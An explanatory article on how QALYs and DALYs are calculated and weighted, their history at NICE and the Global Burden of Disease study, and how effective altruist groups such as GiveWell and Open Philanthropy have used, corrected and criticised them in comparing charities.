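# QALYs and DALYs in effective altruism's comparisons of causes

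## What do QALYs and DALYs measure, and where did they come from?

The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) and the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) are units of health that put illness and early death on a single scale, measured in years. This lets a health service or a donor compare programmes as different as hip replacements and measles vaccines. Health economists developed the QALY from the late 1960s to judge medical treatments. The DALY dates from around 1990, when researchers at Harvard, the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted to know how much health whole populations lose to each disease. Effective altruists, who try to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, later adopted both units to compare charities. Some have since tried to measure the value of preventing human extinction on the same scale.

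One QALY is a year of life in full health, or a longer time in worse health that people judge equally good. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. A useful programme therefore gains QALYs or averts DALYs, and analysts usually state its cost-effectiveness in dollars per QALY gained or DALY averted, where a lower figure is better.

### The formulas, and one case in both units

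To count QALYs, an analyst divides a life into periods, multiplies the length of each by a quality weight, and adds up the results:

QALYs = sum of (years × quality weight)

A weight of 1 stands for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. Ten years at 0.8 followed by five years at 0.4 add up to 10 QALYs. The benefit of a treatment is the total with it minus the total without it.

The DALY has two parts, years of life lost (YLL) and years lived with disability (YLD):

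DALY = YLL + YLD

YLL = number of deaths × standard life expectancy at the age of death

YLD = years lived with the condition × disability weight

A disability weight of 0 means full health and 1 means as bad as being dead, the reverse of the quality weight. The standard life expectancy comes from one reference table used for every country, so a death at 20 counts as the same loss in Malawi as in Japan.

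Suppose a person falls ill at 50 and dies at 70, and the illness has a disability weight of 0.3 and a quality weight of 0.7. Remaining life expectancy at 50 in the reference table is 38 years, so the person dies 18 years early. (Strictly, the years lost are the remaining life expectancy at 70, which is slightly more than 18 because the person has already survived to that age. This example ignores the difference.) The 20 years of illness count as 20 × 0.3 = 6 YLD. Adding the 18 YLL gives a loss of 24 DALYs.

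Suppose that a $22,000 cure at age 50 would have removed the illness and added five healthy years of life. In QALYs, the cure raises the quality weight of twenty years from 0.7 to 1, a gain of 6, and the extra years add 5, for a total of 11. In DALYs, it averts 6 YLD and 5 YLL, also a total of 11, so the cure costs $2,000 per QALY gained or DALY averted.

The two figures agree only because the example uses weights that sum to 1. In practice they may not, because the two sets of weights come from different people answering different questions. If the quality weight were 0.6 and the disability weight were still 0.3, the cure would gain 13 QALYs and still avert 11 DALYs, so it would cost about $1,700 per QALY gained and $2,000 per DALY averted.

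Multiplying years by a weight also assumes that people's preferences meet three conditions, which Joseph Pliskin, Donald Shepard and Milton Weinstein set out in 1980. A person's preferences about quality of life must not depend on how long the life is, and vice versa. The person must be willing to give up the same proportion of their remaining life for better health whether they have ten years left or forty. They must also be neutral about risk, so that ten years for certain is worth as much to them as an even chance of twenty years or none.

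### Where the weights come from

Researchers mostly find the weights for QALYs by asking people to make hypothetical trades. In a *time trade-off*, the respondent imagines ten years in some state of ill health and says how many years in full health would be just as good. An answer of seven years gives the state a weight of 0.7. In a *standard gamble*, the respondent chooses between staying in the state for certain and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills them. The weight is the value of *p* at which the respondent finds the two options equally good. People who dislike risking death will want a high *p*, so the standard gamble tends to produce higher weights than the time trade-off for the same condition.

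Running such interviews for every disease would be slow, so most studies use a questionnaire instead, most commonly the EQ-5D. Patients rate their own mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A separate "value set" then converts each pattern of answers into one number, based on interviews in which members of the general public judged how bad different health states are.

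The newer version of the questionnaire has five levels per question, which makes 3,125 possible states. In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026) conducted 1,200 time trade-off interviews about 102 of these states and used a statistical model to estimate values for the rest. Anxiety and depression and limits on usual activities weigh more heavily in their value set than in the older British one. The older set used data from the early 1990s, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges medicines for the health service in England, doubted that it still matched the public's views.

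In August 2026 NICE confirmed that it would switch to the new set. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb 2026), written for the drug industry's trade body, explains that treatments that lengthen life tend to look more cost-effective than before, and treatments that only improve it tend to look less so. If the public rated the illness of the sick person above at 0.8 instead of 0.7, curing twenty years of it would gain 4 QALYs instead of 6, while a drug that added five years of life without treating the illness would gain 4 instead of 3.5. In the analysis that NICE used for its consultation, the cost per QALY of medicines with no effect on length of life rose by an average of 59%.

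The disability weights in the first Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) came instead from *person trade-offs* made by panels of health professionals. A panel might compare one more year of life for 1,000 healthy people with one more year for some larger number of people who had a given condition. If the panel judged a year for 2,000 blind people equivalent to a year for 1,000 healthy people, blindness would get a weight of 1 − 1,000/2,000 = 0.5.

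Joshua Salomon and colleagues replaced the experts with the public for GBD 2010. Their surveys described two imaginary people in everyday words and asked which was the healthier. When nearly everyone picks the same person, the two conditions must lie far apart in severity; when answers split evenly, they lie close together. A regression turned these splits into distances along a line. To fix that line between 0 and 1, the researchers used further questions in which respondents compared preventing deaths with preventing lasting illness. The surveys reached 30,230 people: household and telephone samples in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and an open web survey. A revision for GBD 2013 added 30,660 from four European countries, making 60,890 in all. Later rounds largely carried over the weights from that revision, some of which are these:

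| Condition | Disability weight |
|---|---|
| Schizophrenia, acute | 0.778 |
| Severe depression | 0.658 |
| AIDS without antiretroviral drugs | 0.582 |
| Moderate depression | 0.396 |
| Blindness | 0.187 |
| HIV under treatment | 0.078 |
| Mild hearing loss | 0.010 |

Blindness had a weight of 0.594 as late as 2004. The most likely reason it later fell is the wording of the question, since people asked who is "healthier" do not think of a blind person as ill. One of the main objections to the DALY is that such a weight may not capture how badly a life goes.

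### The QALY, from kidney patients to NICE

Herbert Klarman and colleagues came close to the idea in 1968, when they compared treatments for chronic kidney failure. They thought that counting only years of survival would miss the benefit of being free from the dialysis machine, so they valued a year with a transplanted kidney a quarter more than a year on dialysis. In 1970 Sol Fanshel and James Bush proposed a general index of health that ran from well-being to death, with grades of lost function in between. Richard Zeckhauser and Donald Shepard put the phrase "quality-adjusted life year" into print in 1976.

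The British economist Alan Williams made the QALY a tool for setting priorities. In 1985 he calculated the cost per QALY of coronary bypass surgery and compared it with those of other procedures, including pacemakers and hip replacements. His league table is a clear forerunner of the charity rankings that effective altruists drew up a generation later, though Williams was dividing a single national health service's budget among its patients.

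NICE has used cost per QALY since its founding in 1999. Its committees consider a new medicine's extra cost over current treatment, divided by the extra QALYs it provides. A drug that costs £60,000 more and provides two more QALYs costs £30,000 per extra QALY. For most of NICE's history the usual limit was between £20,000 and £30,000, so this drug would have been at the top of the range.

That limit has now risen to a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY for medicines and other products that go through a technology appraisal. This is the first change to NICE's standard threshold. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, NICE announced the increase on 1 December 2025 for medicines under consideration from April 2026. The government, rather than NICE, made the decision. Drugs for very rare diseases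 have a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000, and NICE can also apply its methods more flexibly for severe conditions.

NICE already recommended 91% of the medicines it assessed, around 70 a year, and it expected the higher threshold range to add three to five. The threshold is thus partly a political choice about what the health service should pay, and a poor guide to what a year of health is worth or what it costs to buy elsewhere.

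### The DALY and the Global Burden of Disease

The World Bank brought the DALY to a wide audience in its 1993 *World Development Report*, on investing in health. Christopher Murray, then at Harvard, had designed the unit with Alan Lopez of WHO for the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, and he published its technical basis in 1994. Until then, comparisons between diseases had relied mostly on death registers, so conditions such as depression, which disable many more people than they kill, hardly showed up.

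Murray's original DALY included two adjustments that the current one doesn't. The first was a discount of 3% a year, which makes a healthy year 20 years from now count as 1/1.03^20, or about 0.55, of a healthy year today. For the $22,000 cure above, discounting reduces the benefit from 11 units to about 7 and raises the cost per unit from $2,000 to about $3,100. This hardly changes the cure's rank among treatments for 50-year-olds, but it makes the cure less cost-effective relative to anything whose benefits come immediately.

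Economists had a practical reason to discount future health. If they discounted only future money, a programme would look better the longer its funders delayed it, because its cost would shrink and its benefit would not. Murray and Arnab Acharya added a worry about excessive sacrifice in 1997. Wiping out a disease helps every later generation, and without discounting, that endless stream of benefits could justify almost any hardship today. One objection to discounting is that a year of pain is just as painful if it comes later.

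The second adjustment was age weighting. Murray gave a year lived at age *x* a weight of 0.1658 × *x* × e^(−0.04*x*), relative to an average of 1. The weight starts at zero at birth, peaks at about 1.5 at age 25, and drops below 1 again in the mid-fifties. His reason was that children and old people depend on the adults in between, so a young parent's illness harms others besides the patient. Critics objected that this made the health of the very young and the old count for less. With both adjustments, the death of a newborn came to about 33 DALYs and a death between the ages of 5 and 20 to about 36.

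The GBD 2010 team dropped both after consulting philosophers, economists and health researchers. They decided that a DALY should describe how much health people had lost, and that its users should judge whether some people's health, or health in some decades, matters more. Comparing figures published in different years can therefore mislead. The World Bank's report estimated the world's loss in 1990 at 1.36 billion DALYs, while the latest GBD round estimates 2.74 billion for the same year. Much of the gap comes from the end of discounting, and part comes from better data and a longer reference lifespan. Many cost-effectiveness studies still discount. NICE's standard method discounts both costs and QALYs by 3.5% a year, so a QALY in one of its appraisals and a DALY in the GBD can differ even where their weights match.

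Since 2007 the GBD has been based mainly at the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. Murray directs the institute, which received a new ten-year grant in August 2026 (UW News, *With landmark 10-year investment*, 2026). WHO produces a parallel set of figures and released its latest, for 2000 to 2023, in October (WHO, *New WHO estimates show changing global health landscape*, 2026).

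The most recent GBD round covers 375 diseases and injuries in 204 countries and territories. In *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), the GBD 2023 collaborators estimated that the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023 (95% uncertainty interval 2.57 to 3.08 billion), or roughly a third of a year of healthy life per person. The total had risen by 6.1% since 2010, but only because the population had grown and aged. After adjusting for both, the rate fell by 12.6%.

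Non-communicable diseases accounted for 1.80 billion of the total, led by ischaemic heart disease with 193 million and stroke with 157 million. Infections and maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions accounted for 681 million, down from 874 million in 2010. The collaborators attributed nearly half of all DALYs to 88 risk factors that people or governments could in principle change, such as high blood pressure, air pollution and smoking.

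Much of this is modelling, because many countries have no complete register of deaths, let alone of conditions such as back pain. The GBD 2023 collaborators fill the gaps with statistical estimates based on places and years that do have data. When a person has several conditions at once, adding the weights could give a total above 1, which would count a living person as worse off than a dead one. The collaborators instead subtract each weight from 1, multiply the results, and subtract the product from 1. Weights of 0.3 and 0.2 therefore combine to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, rather than the 0.5 that addition would give.

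To decide where to give, a donor needs to know how many DALYs a particular programme averts and how much it spends to avert them. Even a perfect estimate of a disease's burden isn't enough, because one disease may cause a hundred million DALYs a year and have no cheap remedy, while another with a much smaller burden can be treated with a pill that costs less than a dollar.

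## How have effective altruists used them to compare charities?

In 2006 the World Bank, WHO and two partner bodies published the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), which estimated the cost per DALY of more than a hundred health programmes. The philosopher Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. He based one of the founding arguments of effective altruism on DCP2's estimates.

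Ord (2013), in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, looked at 108 of these programmes. The worst averted 0.02 DALYs per $1,000, the median 5 and the best 300. Moving money to the best programme would therefore do 15,000 times as much good if it came from the worst, and 60 times as much if it came from the median. Even among programmes for HIV and AIDS, educating high-risk groups, such as sex workers, averted 1,400 times as many DALYs per dollar as treating Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that often accompanies AIDS.

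Ord knew that the DALY was a rough measure. He thought reasonable disagreements about disability weights or discounting could change a programme's total by a factor of two. That would make a comparison unreliable if the programmes differed by 30%, but it hardly matters when they differ by a factor of a hundred. To allow for errors in the estimates themselves, he supposed that the best programmes were ten times worse than they looked and the worst ten times better, which still left a ratio of 150. He made a similar argument about fairness. He thought it might be unfair to treat a million people in a fairly rich city and neglect the countryside, but not unfair enough to cancel out 99% of the benefit.

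### The guide dog and the eye operation

Ord's best-known illustration compared two ways to help blind people. Training a guide dog and its owner in the United States costs about $40,000. Surgery for trachoma, an infection that scars the eyelids, cost less than $20 per patient in Africa, so Ord concluded that the money for one dog could cure more than 2,000 people of blindness. Peter Singer repeated the comparison in a 2013 TED talk, giving the cost per patient as $20 to $50.

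However, this surgery prevents blindness rather than curing it. As *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017) pointed out, the operation turns inward-growing eyelashes away from the eye before they destroy the cornea. Ord's source gave a price of $7.14 per eye and a success rate of 77%, so two eyes come to 2 × 7.14 / 0.77, or about $18.50. But the 77% is the success rate for correcting eyelids. Calculating the cost of preventing a case of blindness also requires knowing how many of the patients would otherwise have gone blind.

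The charity evaluator GiveWell had noticed this years before. Its *Surgeries performed vs. cases of blindness prevented* (2009) assumed that each operation costs $20 to $60 and that half of the patients relapse. If half of the untreated patients would go blind, preventing one case of blindness costs $80 to $240. If only 5% would, it costs well over $1,000.

In the discussion of the fact-check, an infectious disease doctor who is married to Ord defended a figure of about $100, which would make the ratio 400 to 1. Singer agreed that he should have said "preventing" instead of "curing". He then pointed to GiveWell's newly published estimate that cataract surgery, which does restore sight, costs very roughly $1,000 per severe visual impairment reversed. At that price the ratio is 40 to 1. GiveWell's figure allows for the cost of finding patients, which makes it a safer example than the trachoma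 one, but it doesn't settle what trachoma surgery costs because the operation is different.

Effective altruists have mostly stopped using the comparison. One practical reason, according to Jeff Kaufman (2023) in *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention*, is that anyone persuaded by it will ask where to donate, and no eye-surgery charity had a high-quality evaluation. He prefers to compare what Britain's health service will pay for a QALY with the roughly $100 it costs to gain one through malaria bednets. The British limit was £20,000 to £30,000 when he wrote, which is still a few hundred times as much.

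Ord's broader claim has held up better than his example. In 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), Benjamin Todd checked the claim against other collections of estimates. In the third edition of *Disease Control Priorities*, the top 2.5% of programmes averted 170 DALYs per $1,000, which was 38 times the median and 10 times the mean. He found a similar spread among about 200 British public health programmes, though even the best of these produced fewer healthy years per pound than the average programme in the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities*.

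Todd's main correction is to use the mean as the baseline, because that is the result a donor can expect from picking a programme at random. A few excellent programmes pull the mean far above the median. The best programme in DCP2 is 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst, but only about 13 times as cost-effective as the mean of 23 DALYs per $1,000. Some of that 13-fold gap is probably error, since programmes with overly generous estimates are more likely to top the list. Todd guesses that the best measurable programmes in a field are usually 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the mean, which is still ample reason to compare charities before giving.

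### Why GiveWell did not adopt the DALY

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that do the most good per dollar. GiveWell's *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, a post from August 2008, introduced the DALY and said it was unlikely ever to be the central metric in GiveWell's analysis. In the comments, Karnofsky compared relying on DALYs to publishing an object's volume when people want to know its length, width and height.

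GiveWell's *DALYs and disagreement*, from the same month, illustrated the objection with two programmes. Suppose $450 repairs an obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury that leaves a woman incontinent, and $200 of vaccines prevents a child's death. Hassenfeld thought living with a fistula was worse than death, and one of GiveWell's readers disagreed. Given the two prices, each could decide where to donate. DCP2's summary tables instead listed surgery at $136 per DALY and vaccination at $7. Those numbers already include someone's judgement of how bad a fistula is and how much an infant's life counts, and a donor who disagrees can't recover the original facts from them.

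GiveWell wanted separate figures for life-years saved, adult lives saved, cases of extreme misery averted and people brought to normal health. DCP2 must have estimated most of these figures to calculate its DALYs, but with some exceptions it published only the totals. Three years later, GiveWell found that a total could obscure a great deal.

### The deworming error

DCP2 estimated that treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.41 per DALY. That made deworming the second most cost-effective intervention in global health, after hygiene promotion, and both Giving What We Can and GiveWell cited the figure. According to *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*, GiveWell's staff became suspicious partly because another study's estimate was $280. They spent months in 2011 writing to six scholars before obtaining the spreadsheet behind the $3.41 figure.

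Nearly all of the benefit in the spreadsheet came from preventing one symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. In its figures for Latin America, about 22% of schoolchildren (45,060 of 208,530) had this impairment, which had a disability weight of 0.463. The weight for blindness was then about 0.6. This implied that more than a fifth of the region's schoolchildren were almost as disabled as blind people, and that a single dose of a cheap drug restored them to normal for a year. GiveWell applied these figures to the region's 110 million children and got 11.2 million DALYs a year, compared with an official estimate of 31,000 for the burden of roundworm in the same children.

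Two mistakes had inflated the number of cases. First, the spreadsheet's creator had taken the figures from an ambiguously labelled table that counted children *at risk* of the impairment. Only 5% of those children had it, so this overstated the cases 20-fold. Second, the creator scaled the table's rates per 100,000 children up to a million children but applied the result to a group of 208,530, which overstated the cases roughly another fivefold. The correct share was about 0.23%.

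The disability weight was wrong as well. Two rows were swapped in the published GBD table, so mild cognitive impairment received the 0.463 meant for a blocked intestine instead of its proper weight of 0.024. Colin Mathers, one of the GBD's authors, confirmed the swap and said WHO had already corrected it in its own spreadsheets. The last two errors concerned whipworm. Another pair of weights was swapped, and a symptom was listed as lasting 0.05 years in the spreadsheet but a full year in its source.

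Correcting all five errors raised the cost from $3.41 to $326.43 per DALY. GiveWell thought this was too harsh, because DCP2 had deliberately left out long-term effects. Adding them brought the figure down to $138.28. GiveWell's own best estimate, which used a much lower cost per treated child, was $30 to $80.

All five were errors in the calculation, and a misread table would have spoiled an estimate in lives saved or in dollars just as badly. But the single figure made the mistakes harder to spot, as one would expect from GiveWell's 2008 objection. A worm specialist would have objected at once to the claim that 22% of Latin American schoolchildren were severely impaired, whereas the figure of $3.41 per DALY only makes the treatment look cheap.

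Estimates of cost per DALY can differ widely even when the arithmetic is correct, as they do for schistosomiasis, another worm disease. DCP2 estimated that treating it costs $336 to $692 per DALY, though one page misplaced the decimal point and printed $3.36 to $6.92. Jonah Sinick, a GiveWell volunteer, estimated $28 to $70, mainly because he followed later research in giving the disease a weight of 0.02 to 0.05 instead of about 0.005. Experts can differ that much over how bad a mild chronic illness is, and the cost per DALY changes by the same factor.

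GiveWell decided to put little trust in DCP2 figures that it couldn't check. Two philosophers from the effective altruist movement thought it might overreact. Nick Beckstead still saw a 90% chance that another highly rated DCP2 estimate was free of a hundredfold arithmetical error, and a 70% chance that it was free of a tenfold one. William MacAskill, who co-founded Giving What We Can, agreed that DCP2 had lost its authority but argued for more research into cost-effectiveness, since such simple checks had improved an estimate so much.

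### GiveWell's moral weights

GiveWell at first left value judgements to its donors, but to choose between bednets, which save lives, and cash transfers, which raise incomes, it had to decide how much each outcome was worth. DALYs couldn't help with this because they leave out income. GiveWell (2020) also objected that DALYs treat the death of a newborn as worse than that of an older child, when many people think the opposite.

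GiveWell used a set of "moral weights", which are values for different outcomes on one scale. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1. At first, staff members each proposed their own values and GiveWell combined the results. By early 2019, this method produced values of 48 for averting a child's death and 85 for averting an adult's.

GiveWell then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, who were more like the people GiveWell's grants help. IDinsight asked respondents what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, and had them choose between a programme that saved lives in their community and one that gave out cash. Respondents valued saving lives, especially those of young children, more highly relative to income than GiveWell's staff had.

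GiveWell accepted the direction of this result but not the exact numbers. Many respondents put the value of a life above $10 million, and the sample appeared to value children of seven and eight far more than those of six or nine, probably because the sample was small. GiveWell settled on a weight of 100 for any death, child or adult. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors to compare deaths at different ages and used their answers to vary the weight by age.

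| Outcome | Early 2019 | After the survey | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Averting a child's death | 48 | 100 | 134 (at age five) |
| Averting an adult's death | 85 | 100 | 86 (at age forty) |

GiveWell currently assigns a weight of 84 to averting a newborn's death and 12 to averting the death of someone over 80. Averting one year lived with disability (YLD) counts as 2.3. GiveWell derived that figure by dividing the value of averting a death by the average years of life remaining, using only ages ten and over. Its calculations therefore still use disability weights from the Global Burden of Disease (GBD), but only as one input.

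GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, published in July 2025, compares two programmes in a simple example. The first prevents a severe mobility impairment, with a disability weight of about 0.4, in 100 people for 30 years. Its value is 0.4 × 100 × 30 × 2.3 = 2,760 units. The second averts 100 deaths, valued at 100 units each, for a total of 10,000 units. If both cost the same, the second does about 3.6 times as much good.

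The weight on income matters even more. GiveWell very roughly estimates that $10,000 could double the consumption of 15 people for a year through cash transfers, correct clubfoot in eight children or prevent two children from dying of malaria. On GiveWell's current weights (2025), correcting clubfoot is worth 30 units per child and averting the death of a child aged one to four is worth 127. The cash transfers therefore come to 15 units, counting only their direct effect, compared with 240 for treating clubfoot and 254 for preventing malaria deaths. A small change in a weight could put clubfoot ahead of malaria, but it would take a very large change for cash to match either.

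GiveWell has not changed its standard weights since then, but it no longer applies them to everything. In September 2025 GiveWell (2025) announced that it would give income gains double weight when judging programmes that raise incomes, so that averting a death equals about 50 doublings of consumption instead of 100. It planned to spend up to $10 million on such programmes in the first year, less than 3% of the $397 million it had directed in 2024. The work was continuing in 2026, when Hassenfeld said in GiveWell's *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty* that these questions have no clear true answers and that GiveWell has no particular advantage in finding them. More money now depends on the answers, as GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion this year, up from $418 million in 2025.

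More surveys may not settle the matter either. In 2025 IDinsight ran new pilots in Kenya and India, trying several techniques meant to make people answer hypothetical questions more realistically. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of them made the answers more consistent. The results in Kenya were close to those from 2019. About a quarter of respondents said that no number of cash transfers would outweigh one more child's life. Some of them may have misunderstood the question, but many gave moral reasons, and such refusals can't be averaged into an exchange rate between cash transfers and lives.

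### Open Philanthropy's price for a DALY

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, kept the DALY and put a dollar value on it. Its unit of value is the benefit of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar does 100 times as much good for someone who earns $500. This method does not cover grants to protect the far future.

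Until 2021 Open Philanthropy valued averting a DALY at $50,000 in these units. It then doubled the value to $100,000, partly because IDinsight's respondents had valued a year of life at 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. It also set a bar of roughly 1,000 times, meaning each dollar granted should produce about $1,000 of benefit. A health programme meets that bar if it averts a DALY for $100 or less.

How much this allows for saving a child depends on how many DALYs a child's death represents, and Open Philanthropy considered three ways to count them. The GBD's reference table gives more than 84 for any death under five. Using life expectancy in Kenya gives 68. Using GiveWell's moral weights gives 51, because an adult's death corresponds to about 32 DALYs and GiveWell values a young child's death from malaria at about 1.6 times that.

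| Method | DALYs per death under five | Highest acceptable cost at $100 per DALY |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's moral weights | 51 | $5,100 |
| Life expectancy in Kenya | 68 | $6,800 |
| GBD reference table | over 84 | over $8,400 |

Open Philanthropy chose 51, largely to stay in line with GiveWell. As a result, it doubled the value of a DALY but raised the value of saving a young child by only about half. The GBD's higher figure suits comparisons between countries. But a funder estimating how many years a grant will add has more reason to use local life expectancy or a lower figure, because the children a programme saves are probably poorer and sicker than average.

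The organisation is now called Coefficient Giving. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* still values a healthy year at about $100,000 in the same units, but the bar has risen to around 2,000 times, or roughly $50 per healthy year. Coefficient Giving applies this bar to speculative grants too. In one example, a team wants $350,000 to develop a portable scanner that detects lead in paint. Coefficient Giving estimates the chances that the scanner will work, that regulators will use it and that paint makers will then remove the lead. The expected benefit is about 23,000 healthy years, or about $15 per healthy year.

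A figure like that depends far more on the guessed probabilities than on the value assigned to a DALY. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) gives a rare measure of how much such guesses can differ. Researchers from the two organisations assessed a sample of each other's grants. Coefficient Giving's estimates were on average only 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants, but about three times as high for its own, many of which were for research or changes in policy. The organisations' moral weights differ much less, as Coefficient Giving values health, relative to income, only 25% more than GiveWell does.

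## What do the metrics leave out or get wrong?

The disability weights that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving rely on come from members of the public, as do most of the quality weights behind QALYs. Most of these people have never had the conditions they are judging.

### Imagining an illness and having it

People with a chronic illness or disability generally rate their lives higher than people who only imagine having the same condition do. Menzel, Dolan and colleagues, in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, suggest that much of this gap may arise because patients have had the chance to adapt. Attention also contributes to the gap. In *Using Happiness to Value Health*, Dolan (2011) gives the example of walking with a cane, which people imagine thinking about most of the time but actual users rarely think about.

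Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, trace the problem to two meanings of "utility". Decision utility, which a time trade-off measures, is how much people want an outcome. Experienced utility is how the outcome feels to live through. They argue that economists should measure experience more directly, because what people want is a poor guide to it.

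The difference between people's preferences about health and its effect on their happiness matters most for mental illness. In British and American survey data, Dolan found that mental health and vitality were much more strongly associated with happiness than physical functioning and pain were. But when people are asked how many years of life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, for better health, physical functioning and pain count for as much as mental health, and sometimes more. Dupret and McGuire's *WELLBY-DALY conversions* cites a 2012 comparison by Dolan and Robert Metcalfe, which found that the public would give up about as much to avoid moderate mobility problems as moderate mental health problems, even though the mental health problems were ten times worse for life satisfaction.

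Some of that difference comes from the question itself, since low mood is a symptom of depression and also lowers how satisfied people say they are. But people with more experience of depression also judge it to be worse, whereas more experience of most physical disabilities leads people to judge them less bad.

The best defence of the public's weights is that people adapt to illness or disability partly by wanting less. A climber who loses the use of her legs may take up chess and end up as satisfied as before, but few people would say a cure is worth nothing to her. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that health agencies should measure health itself, meaning how well the body and mind function, rather than its effect on wellbeing. Another argument for asking the public is that they pay for the health service, and do so before they know which illnesses they will get.

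These are good reasons not to use patients' ratings alone for conditions such as paralysis. They are much weaker reasons to accept the weights for depression, because patients mostly don't adapt to depression.

Switching to patients' ratings would also not always help patients. If the public gives a disability a quality weight of 0.7 and people who have it give it 0.9, curing it for ten years gains 3 QALYs using the public's weight but only 1 using the patients'. Saving the life of someone who will live ten more years with the disability gains 7 QALYs using the public's weight and 9 using the patients'.

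### Does a year with a disability count for less?

The British philosopher John Harris objected to any such difference in the value of saving a life. Suppose two people need the same operation to survive, and each would then live ten more years, one in full health and one with a disability weighted at 0.7. Saving the first gains 10 QALYs and saving the second gains 7, so a health service that maximises QALYs would save the first. In 1987 Harris called this "double jeopardy", because the second patient is already unlucky enough to have a disability and then gets lower priority for lifesaving treatment as a result. He thought that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to do so, however long or good the rest of their life will be.

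Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson replied in 1995. They argued that self-interested people who didn't know whether they would be disabled would want the health service to favour the years they would value most, and so would accept QALYs. Singer later put a dilemma to disability advocates, arguing that if life with quadriplegia is as good as life without it, curing it brings no health benefit.

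The 1995 argument depends on what the imagined people want. Someone who mainly feared being passed over for a lifesaving operation might prefer an equal chance for everyone, which is close to Harris's view. Singer's dilemma is harder to answer, but it only shows that a disability can make a life worse. One can accept that and still think a hospital should ignore the disability when deciding whom to save.

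The DALY raises the same problem less visibly. The Global Burden of Disease study counts the full years of life lost when a blind person dies. But an analyst calculating the benefit of preventing that death also has to count the years of blindness that follow. Keeping a blind 50-year-old alive for 38 years averts 38 years of life lost but adds 38 × 0.187, or about 7, years lived with disability. It therefore averts a net 31 DALYs, compared with 38 for a sighted person.

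In 1997, Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson argued that the DALY's designers had confused measuring a burden with deciding whom to help. They also objected that the DALY ignores people's circumstances. The same impairment is a heavier burden on someone without money, family support or public services, so a fair measure of burden would take account of those circumstances.

One alternative is to give every added year of life the same value. Erik Nord and other health economists developed the idea in the 1990s, and the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American body that assesses drug prices, now publishes a version called "equal value of life years gained" alongside QALYs. Quality weights still apply to improvements in the years a patient would have lived anyway. In simplified form, with each added year counted as 1, it works like this:

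| Ten added years | QALYs gained | Equal-value life years gained |
|---|---|---|
| In full health | 10 | 10 |
| With a disability weighted at 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| With a disability weighted at 0.7 | 7 | 10 |

The equal-value measure removes the discrimination, but it fails to count some benefits to disabled patients. If one drug gives them ten more years at a quality of life of 0.7 and another gives them ten at 0.9, the measure scores the drugs the same.

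American law restricts the use of QALYs on these grounds, though it doesn't stop private organisations from calculating them. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and some disabled people, to decide coverage or payment by a threshold based on QALYs or a similar measure that values a life less because of disability. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, but forbids it to use research in a way that treats extending an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person's life as worth less. A 2024 health department rule forbids hospitals, state programmes and others that receive the department's money to deny or limit care using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability.

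The objection is weaker against the comparisons effective altruists usually make. A charity that hands out bednets doesn't check who is disabled, so the weights rarely determine which individuals it saves.

### Health and the rest of life

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours has complained about press reports that effective altruists want to maximise QALYs. He wrote that most effective altruists care about wellbeing, and that health is only one part of it. He partly blamed effective altruists themselves, who often use QALYs as an example when asked how they measure "good".

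Derek Foster, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, listed five problems with QALYs and DALYs in *Health and happiness research topics*:

1. They neglect the consequences of health programmes for anything other than health.
2. They rely on poorly informed judgements by the general public.
3. They fail to register extreme suffering, or happiness.
4. They capture some effects on other people but not all.
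5. They are of little use for choosing between sectors or causes.

In a comparison of six health questionnaires, people's answers to the EQ-5D explained only about 25% of the variation in their wellbeing. An Australian questionnaire that also asks about relationships, coping and self-worth explained 40% to 60%, but it takes about five minutes to fill in, while the EQ-5D takes less than one.

Effects on other people are hard to account for because nobody knows how much the weights already include them. Some respondents in a time trade-off refuse to give up years of life because they are thinking of their children. An analyst who then adds the burden on the family separately counts part of it twice.

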